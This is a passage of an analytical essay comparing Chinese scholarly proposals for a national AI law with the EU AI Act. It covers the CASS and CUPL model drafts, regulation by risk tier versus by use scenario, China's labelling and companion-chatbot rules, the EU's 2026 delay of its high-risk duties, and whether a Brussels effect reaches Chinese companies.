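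Xu and Zhang name Zhang Linghan and Zeng Xiong (曾雄) as supporters of a unified law. Zeng's article dates from 2022, when the EU AI Act was still a proposal. Zhang Linghan (2024), in *What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?*, wants a statute of "general provisions" (总则式) that the state would improve step by step. Ding does not rule out a unified law, and Zhang Linghan does not expect one to settle everything, so they disagree mostly about whether it should come first.

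Shen Weixing proposed a compromise called general-plus-specific legislation (总分式立法), in which one framework statute contains the common rules and separate rules cover particular uses. Xu and Zhang adopt this approach. They want regulators in fields such as medicine, finance and transport to write the detailed rules, and they want to move the main content of China's three departmental rules into the framework statute. In *Path Choice for Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Wang Tianfan (王天凡, 2024) also favors combining general and sectoral regulation.

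Xu and Zhang point out that the EU's reasons for a single statute do not apply to China. The Commission had considered legislating sector by sector, but 27 member states might have written conflicting rules, and the EU cannot negotiate a new law for every new application. China is a unitary state and can issue rules quickly.

But China has its own reasons for a statute. In *Artificial Intelligence Law: Necessity and Feasibility*, a 2024 symposium with Yang Jianjun (杨建军), Zhang Linghan and others, Zhou Hui (周辉) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) argues that the low rank of the existing rules limits what they can cover and how regulators can enforce them. Xu and Zhang add that several ministries share supervision and may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps. A statute could settle who is responsible, which is hard to do through one ministry's rules.

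The compromise could also create a patchwork of rules much like the one the Commission feared in the EU. In Xu and Zhang's summary of Shen's proposal, local legislatures would write the rules for particular settings. A company selling hiring software across China might then have to follow different rules in different cities.

### The scholars' drafts

By then, two groups had written scholars' drafts, which are model laws without legal force. CASS released the first version of its Model Law in August 2023 and had reached version 2.0 by the following spring. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) presents the first version in English. Scholars from seven universities and research institutions, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), unveiled the other group's draft in March 2024. Global Times,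 a Chinese state newspaper, noted that the European Parliament had adopted the AI Act the week before.

Neither draft organises its rules around the EU's four tiers. The CASS draft requires a government licence for activities on a "negative list". For other activities, a company only has to file with the regulator, and only if it offers AI to more than a certain number of users. The CUPL group's draft puts extra duties on "critical AI" (关键人工智能), which means AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability.

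| | EU AI Act, 2024 text | CASS draft 2.0 | CUPL group's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the heaviest duties | Listed high-risk uses, and the largest general-purpose models | Activities on the negative list | Critical AI |
| Main control | Conformity assessment before sale, mostly by the provider itself | Government licence, for development as well as supply | Risk assessment, disclosure of risks and emergency planning |
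| Regulator | National authorities, with the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models | One national AI authority | An AI authority that sets and updates the grades |
| Free open-source AI | Exempt from many duties, but not for high-risk or prohibited uses | Reduced or no liability, on certain conditions | Reduced liability, except for intent or gross negligence |

Zhou Hui says in the symposium that the CASS drafters avoided risk grades because unclear standards would leave companies unsure of their position and raise their costs. A list is clearer, but someone still has to judge which activities are dangerous enough to include. Zhou also writes that the law needs special arrangements for "high-risk AI", so the concept remains even without the tiers. For listed activities, the CASS draft is stricter than the Act. If hiring software were on the list, a Chinese company would need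 a licence even to begin developing it, which a European company can do without permission.

Zhang Linghan said in Hong Kong that using the term "critical AI" avoids condemning a technology too early. Yet Zhang had criticised the EU's list for reflecting how important AI uses are, and the CUPL group's draft grades AI partly by its importance to the economy and society and partly by the harm it might do. The two positions are compatible if Zhang objects to the EU calling important uses risky, in which case the dispute is partly over a label. The draft also has a chapter on nine special applications, including AI in courts, medicine and biometrics, which the Act treats as high-risk in many cases.

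Cheng Ying (程莹), an engineer at a state research institute, told Global Times that the EU had set up four levels of risk while the Chinese draft regulated only critical AI. The contrast is smaller than it sounds because, as Cheng wrote in the symposium two months later, most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk AI. Cheng recommended there that China also define a limited high-risk category.

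The Act's exemption for open-source AI, which developers release for others to use and modify, removes regulatory duties, while other laws decide who compensates a victim. Shen Weixing mixed these two kinds of law by treating the exemption and the CUPL group's draft as similar rules on liability. A Chinese developer could benefit from the draft's liability rule and still have safety duties, or be exempt from safety duties and still be liable for harm.

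An updated academic proposal in April 2025 recommended clearer fair-use rules for training open-source models and more protection for generative AI providers when users infringe other people's rights, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025).

### China as a "companion" regulator

In *Paternal Control, Night-Watchman Care and Companion Regulation* (2025), Ling Bin (凌斌) and Ma Runyi (马润艺) of Peking University place the Chinese approach in a worldwide comparison of three models. The EU acts like a protective parent, with strict general rules to prevent harm. The United States acts like a night watchman, relying mainly on existing laws and agencies to respond when something goes wrong. China and Britain practise "companion regulation" (伴侣型监管), in which the government supports companies and watches them closely, through rules for particular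 technologies and industries. The name comes partly from companionate marriage, although Ling and Ma say the relationship between government and companies is close but not equal.

They expect many countries to follow the EU through the Brussels effect, but think countries with ambitions in the AI industry lean towards the Chinese and British model. Their most useful comparison is between the Cyberspace Administration of China and Britain's data protection regulator. Both took the lead on AI and filled gaps between other agencies, though neither was set up for AI.

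Ling and Ma's grouping of China with Britain reflects how governments organise regulation more than how much they demand. They write that China requires a security review before a company launches a new generative AI service, and they compare this requirement to Europe's preventive approach. Britain has no such requirement, so on this point China fits their description of a protective parent better than Britain does.

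In *How Can Law Realize Dynamic Governance* (2025), Ji Weidong (季卫东) and Zhao Zerui (赵泽睿) compare the EU, the United States and Japan, and find that all three treat law as a government's tool for carrying out a fixed idea of governance. They want China to do better with a unified law that involves more parties.

### A hiring tool and a chatbot under both systems

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and another company offers a general chatbot to the public.

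Under the Act's 2024 text, the hiring software is high-risk, and the vendor cannot use the exemption for minor tasks because the software profiles applicants. The vendor must therefore meet the full set of provider duties. The employer must keep the software's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the software is in use. A rejected applicant can ask what part the software played in the decision. In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Wolfgang Däubler (2024) adds that employers must train their staff to use AI, and that the Act may prohibit software that analyses employees' emotions.

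In China, the algorithm rule applies if a public recruitment website uses the software to rank candidates, but not if an employer runs it in-house, even though the consequences for an applicant may be the same. The PIPL applies in both cases. It has rules on automated decisions and also requires the website or employer to assess the effects on personal information before using the software. Since March 2026, the developer may also need an ethics review, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. But China does not impose technical duties on the vendor as detailed as the EU's.

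The positions are reversed for the chatbot. In the EU, its provider needs no approval before launch and, besides the disclosure duty, mainly has to mark the output in a form that computers can detect. In Hong Kong, Hacker regretted that even the extra duties for the largest underlying models do not include moderating content such as hate speech and fake news.

In China, a chatbot's provider is responsible for the chatbot's output and may need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The provider must also handle complaints and protect minors. Since September 2025, the output has needed both visible labels and hidden identifiers in the file data. For chatbots that act as companions, The Legal 500 also lists safeguards against emotional dependence, in effect since July 2026.

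The EU therefore regulates the hiring tool more heavily, while China regulates the chatbot more heavily. If China copied the EU's tiers, its job applicants would gain protection, but chatbot providers would keep their existing duties unless China also repealed the rules that impose them.

### Whether scenario-based regulation is different in kind

The EU's high-risk list already consists largely of scenarios, such as hiring, marking exams and controlling borders. The same language model can be minimal-risk when it drafts an advertisement and high-risk when it sorts job applications. Xu and Zhang are therefore mostly wrong to say that the Act ignores how a system's risk changes with its setting. Their criticism is fairer for general-purpose models, where the threshold for extra duties depends on the computing power used in training.

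The approaches differ more in the duties that follow classification. The EU applies the same seven articles to exam-marking software and border-control systems, although providers can take each system's purpose into account. Under scenario-based regulation, education and border authorities would each set the duties for systems in their own field. Those duties might fit better, but people would have little protection in any field whose regulator had not yet set them.

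Xu and Zhang keep the grades, and even the terms "high-risk" and "prohibited", so their proposal amounts to a more flexible version of the EU's approach. Ding's proposal is fundamentally different because it moves most duties from AI developers to users and, for companies, relies on lawsuits after harm instead of checks before sale. China's current rules also differ considerably from Ding's model, since they sort AI by technology and put many of their heaviest duties on providers before launch.

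## What the EU and China enacted by 2026, and how scholars responded

At the end of 2026, Chinese scholars still had no official draft of an AI law, though they had debated its design for years. The EU had begun to enforce parts of the AI Act by then but had postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which Chinese critics had discussed most.

### China's missing AI law

The State Council drafts many of China's bills and submits them to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions. The State Council's annual legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, which Xu and Zhang cite, listed a draft AI law among the bills it was "preparing to submit" (预备提请), a weaker commitment than a plan to submit. The Standing Committee's five-year plan, published between those two, omitted the draft law.

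In 2025 the State Council stopped listing a draft law by name and wrote only of advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The State Council and the Standing Committee both used that phrase in their 2026 plans, published on 11 May. *Put Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development in a Prominent Position*, in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报, 2026), quotes both plans. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation". The Standing Committee put the project on its preparatory list, without a date for a first reading. It asked the responsible bodies to research and draft the legislation, and said it would schedule a review "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议).

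Officials repeated the promise later in the year. On 31 July Jiang Yi (蒋毅), spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said that work on the law would speed up, according to IT Home's *NDRC to Accelerate the Legislative Process for the AI Law* (2026). The agency held another briefing on 3 November, and the next day Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reported that the country still had no national AI statute. As far as public reporting shows, no comprehensive AI bill was before China's legislature at the start of December 2026.

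The phrase "healthy development" and the planning agency's role in announcing the work suggest a law meant to promote the industry as well as restrain it. Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋) of CASS, whom Legal Daily interviewed about the plans, wants that emphasis. Like Ding, Zhi would write rules for particular fields first, and would delay a unified law until legislators understand how the technology develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules perform. But Zhi would also move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment out of departmental rules and into higher-ranking law. Dai Xin (戴昕) of Peking University, in the same interview, wants the law to concentrate on a framework that sets out which values the whole industry must attend to, which body makes each decision and what procedure it follows. China could follow either scholar's advice and pass a statute without anything like the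 EU's list of high-risk uses.

### What China passed instead

In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法), which took effect that September. The measures require visible labels and hidden identifiers. Online platforms must also check files that users upload for the hidden identifier and tell viewers whether the material is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so.

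The AI Act has also required machine-readable marks since August 2026. China's requirement took effect almost a year earlier, and its deep synthesis rule had required a technical mark since January 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. The Brussels effect cannot easily explain this similarity. Shen Weixing's explanation, that governments facing the same problem adopt similar rules, fits better.

China also regulates human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, under interim measures (人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法) in force since 15 July 2026. The EU has no separate rules for these services, which fall under the Act's general disclosure duty and its ban on harmful manipulation.

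An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, put AI into a national statute. The new article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. Zhi considers the article a solid legal basis for AI governance, but it gives companies no specific duties. Ministries still set the detailed obligations, one technology or service at a time.

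### The EU's new timetable

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act in its Digital Omnibus package. It wanted the duties for high-risk AI systems to start only when the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were ready. The European Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), so support for amending the Act extended well beyond the Act's opponents.

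Parliament approved the final text on 16 June. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote, followed on 29 June, and its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the new high-risk dates. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
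|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Disclosure duties under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
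| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent, and on child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Some Chinese commentary was out of date on this. On 12 July, the economist Zhang Rui (张锐, 2026) wrote in *The EU's AI Governance Completes a Major Strategic Shift* that the EU institutions were still negotiating and that the high-risk duties would depend on regulators' readiness. By then, both Parliament and the Council had approved fixed dates for those duties.

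Besides the delay, the EU exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements, leaving the Commission to add AI safety rules under machinery law. It also banned a new kind of product and gave the Commission's AI Office more control over systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Zhang Rui describes the package as a move from exporting rules to balancing regulation with industrial development. This description fits the relief for business well but leaves out the new ban and the AI Office's greater control.

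The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It shares enforcement of the disclosure duties and prohibitions with national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission acknowledged there that effective enforcement would also depend on member states naming and properly funding their authorities.

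### Does the delay count against the Brussels effect?

*Implementation Pressures and the Regulatory Spillover of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2026 article in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, argues that the Act's practical difficulties limit its influence abroad. It calls this influence rule spillover (规则外溢), the effect of one jurisdiction's domestic rules on others.

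The argument starts from four pressures:

- The Act is highly technical, so both regulators and companies need a great deal of expertise.
- The EU and its member states share the work of running it, which raises costs.
- Staggered start dates soften the shock, but they also leave countries moving at different speeds and companies unsure what applies.
- The Act overlaps with other EU laws on digital services and products.

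A law like the AI Act works only where enforcement is strong. Europe's AI industry is also less competitive than its rivals, and the European market is relatively unattractive. The article concludes that other countries are unlikely to copy the whole Act, and that China should adopt individual tools from it.

*Compliance and Risk Prevention under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wang Zhipeng 王志鹏 and Qu Guangyi 曲光毅, 2026) supports this account of the pressures. The paper, written at East China University of Political Science and Law for Chinese companies going abroad, also attributes the postponement to late standards and slow preparation by member states.

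It is harder to infer weak spillover from those pressures, because a legislature can copy a law before anyone knows how well it works. China issued its standard on personal information in December 2017, five months before the GDPR began to apply. Foreign governments have been able to use the AI Act's text as a model since 2024, regardless of any changes to its timetable.

For companies the delay matters more. Until a duty applies, a company has no legal need to change its European product, so it has no new compliance work to extend to other countries. If few companies meet the high-risk requirements worldwide before December 2027, that will be almost no evidence about whether they would have done so under a binding law. Of the duties already in force, the copyright duty on general-purpose models provides the best test, at least as Philipp Hacker reads it. Any Brussels effect among companies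 should appear there early.

The delay is some evidence against the Brussels effect, but it does not show that the effect has failed. Bradford's conditions include the capacity to enforce rules and a preference for strict ones. The EU postponed the high-risk duties because it was not ready and because it wanted to reduce the burden on business. These reasons weaken the case that it meets either condition. The GDPR, by contrast, began to apply on the date its legislators had set. A second postponement, or a cut in the high-risk duties, would be much stronger evidence than the first delay.

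The point about Europe's AI industry has the same weakness as Su and Shen's similar claim. A region that builds few models can still buy many, and the attractiveness of its market matters more than how many it builds.

Ben Crum, of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, offers a different standard in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025). He contrasts Bradford's theory with "experimentalist governance", in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators around the world work out their rules in a more cooperative, open-ended way. By that standard, revising the Act after a bad start could be a sign of learning. But almost any revision could then count as learning, so the standard is little help in deciding whether the Act has failed.

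### Borrowing tools, and how much they bring with them

*Implementation Pressures* recommends that China use risk-based regulation, staggered implementation and regulatory sandboxes, and involve companies and other groups in governance. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market.

Sandboxes have the widest support among Chinese authors. Xu and Zhang explain that a developer usually learns of a system's dangers before the government does, but has reason to keep quiet for fear of penalties. In a sandbox, it can disclose them without facing an administrative fine. Xu and Zhang also warn that companies may use their better knowledge to bend the standards in their own favour, so they want outside auditors to check the results. The EU has limited experience to pass on, however, and its amendment gives national authorities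 until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes.

The recommendation to stagger implementation is in tension with the complaint that staggering has caused confusion in Europe. The two are compatible if most of the confusion comes from 27 countries preparing at different speeds, which one central government could partly avoid. Risk-based regulation raises a bigger problem because the EU organised the whole Act around it. If China adopted it in full, there would be little difference between borrowing a tool and borrowing the template. Even the selective borrowing that the article recommends would count as EU influence in the loose sense of the Brussels effect.

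By 2026 the case for closer alignment had become rather weak. In 2024, Wang Chunxiao and Li Huaisheng had recommended a risk-based framework adapted to Chinese conditions. Sun Jin (孙晋) and Paziliya Yusufu (帕孜丽娅·玉苏甫, 2026), in *Legislative Observations on Global AI Governance*, want sandboxes and more international cooperation to narrow the differences between national rules. That would bring Chinese and European law closer, but both sides would have to change their rules.

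### A Chinese version of the Brussels effect

Other authors want Chinese AI law to influence regulation abroad. Su and Shen end their 2024 article by proposing a "Chinese version of the Brussels effect" (中国版"布鲁塞尔效应"). China would pass a basic AI law with general principles and fairly light limits on research, then add strict special rules for the most widely used systems. Legislators would deliberately apply Bradford's conditions to those rules by relying on the size of the Chinese market, choosing targets that cannot move away, and setting standards that companies cannot confine to one country. China's lead in AI would help legislators see which risks needed regulating.

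Su and Shen explain how a company might escape the EU's rules by making a cheap European edition, but they do not explain what would stop it from making a Chinese one. China's current rules are especially easy to confine to one market. A provider that offers a service to the public in mainland China must file its algorithm with a Chinese regulator and follow Chinese content rules for that service, but it does not have to change what it sells in other countries, such as Brazil.

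Xu and Zhang write that China's internal market, compared with the EU's, is not yet large enough to support strict regulation, so such regulation would do little to help China against giant foreign companies. They give no figures, and the claim is surprising because China has roughly three times the EU's population. But Bradford measures market power by what a foreign company would lose by staying out. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so they would lose little if China excluded them. Xu and Zhang may therefore be right that China lacks this kind of power, though the reason has more to do with access to the market than with its size.

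Their doubt also undercuts their proposal for a Chinese law with worldwide influence. China can write extraterritorial reach into a statute regardless of the size of its market. But it would need some form of pressure other than access to its market to enforce that statute against a company with no Chinese customers, staff or assets.

A year later, Shen Wei returned to the question with a different co-author, Chenxu Anli (陈徐安黎), in *The Interaction between International Law and Domestic Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They base their argument on speed. They think the EU's fixed risk grades adapt badly to a fast-changing technology, while China can regulate a particular use as soon as it causes trouble. Their example is China's generative AI measures, which they say took about three months from public consultation to implementation (it was closer to four). They admit that the Chinese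 system is less coherent as a result.

They want China to bring rules that work well at home into international negotiations. A state with an effective domestic system has an advantage there, because it is politically easier for it to adopt an international rule that resembles its own. They cite the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which takes a risk-based approach like the AI Act's, as an example of domestic law shaping international law. They suggest several channels for China, including the United Nations, a world AI cooperation organisation that Beijing proposed in 2025, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which encourages members to base their regulations on international standards.

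This might work, but it would be rule spillover through diplomacy rather than a Brussels effect, which by definition operates without treaties. The evidence for it is also thinner than Shen and Chenxu suggest. They cite a July 2024 UN resolution on building AI capacity, which China sponsored and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. That is impressive diplomatic support for broad principles, but it did not commit those countries to algorithm filing or any other Chinese rule. China's speed in making rules would also be hard to export, because another government could copy the text of a Chinese measure without being able to copy the administrative system that produced it in a few months.

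Shen and Chenxu also find that China has not yet written many of the principles it promotes abroad into its own specific AI rules. They want a future AI law to open with these principles, which would tie China more closely to international agreements before it tried to influence them.

### What Chinese companies are doing

The most direct test of the Brussels effect on Chinese companies would be whether they follow the AI Act outside Europe, but there is very little evidence on this, and what exists is mostly advice. In *The Impact of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act on Beijing's Technology Industry*, Jia Ruizhe (贾瑞哲) and Li Yang (李杨, 2025) urged companies in Beijing to adjust their cross-border business and technology. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose models in August 2025, but the code is voluntary,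 so a company can obey the Act without signing it.

Wang and Qu, who give the most detailed guidance, tell companies to build separate versions where the Act bans a function. Software that infers workers' emotions or people's sensitive characteristics should have those functions disabled in its EU version, or reliably blocked by location, because a clause in the user agreement is not enough. But they also expect EU compliance work to be useful elsewhere. A company that has set up risk management, data governance, documentation and human oversight for Europe can draw on that work when other countries introduce similar rules.

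This is roughly what one would expect if companies can separate some duties but not others. The Brussels effect is limited, though, because a company may reuse its paperwork and procedures in several countries while still selling the banned function at home.

Wang and Qu are more cautious than Xu and Zhang about the charge that the Act is aimed at foreigners. They find that nationality plays no part in the Act's categories or penalties, and they do not see sufficient evidence that the EU will enforce it differently against Chinese companies. But they think selective enforcement is possible, given the EU's wider policy of reducing its dependence on China.

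Wang and Qu's advice on the new timetable gives companies another reason to keep separate versions. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the EU market before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling the same model there afterwards, as long as it does not significantly change the design. They therefore suggest planning when to freeze a version and when to upgrade it. A company that froze its European version in 2027 and kept improving its Chinese one would have two products because of the Act, whereas Bradford's theory predicts that it would have a single product for both markets.
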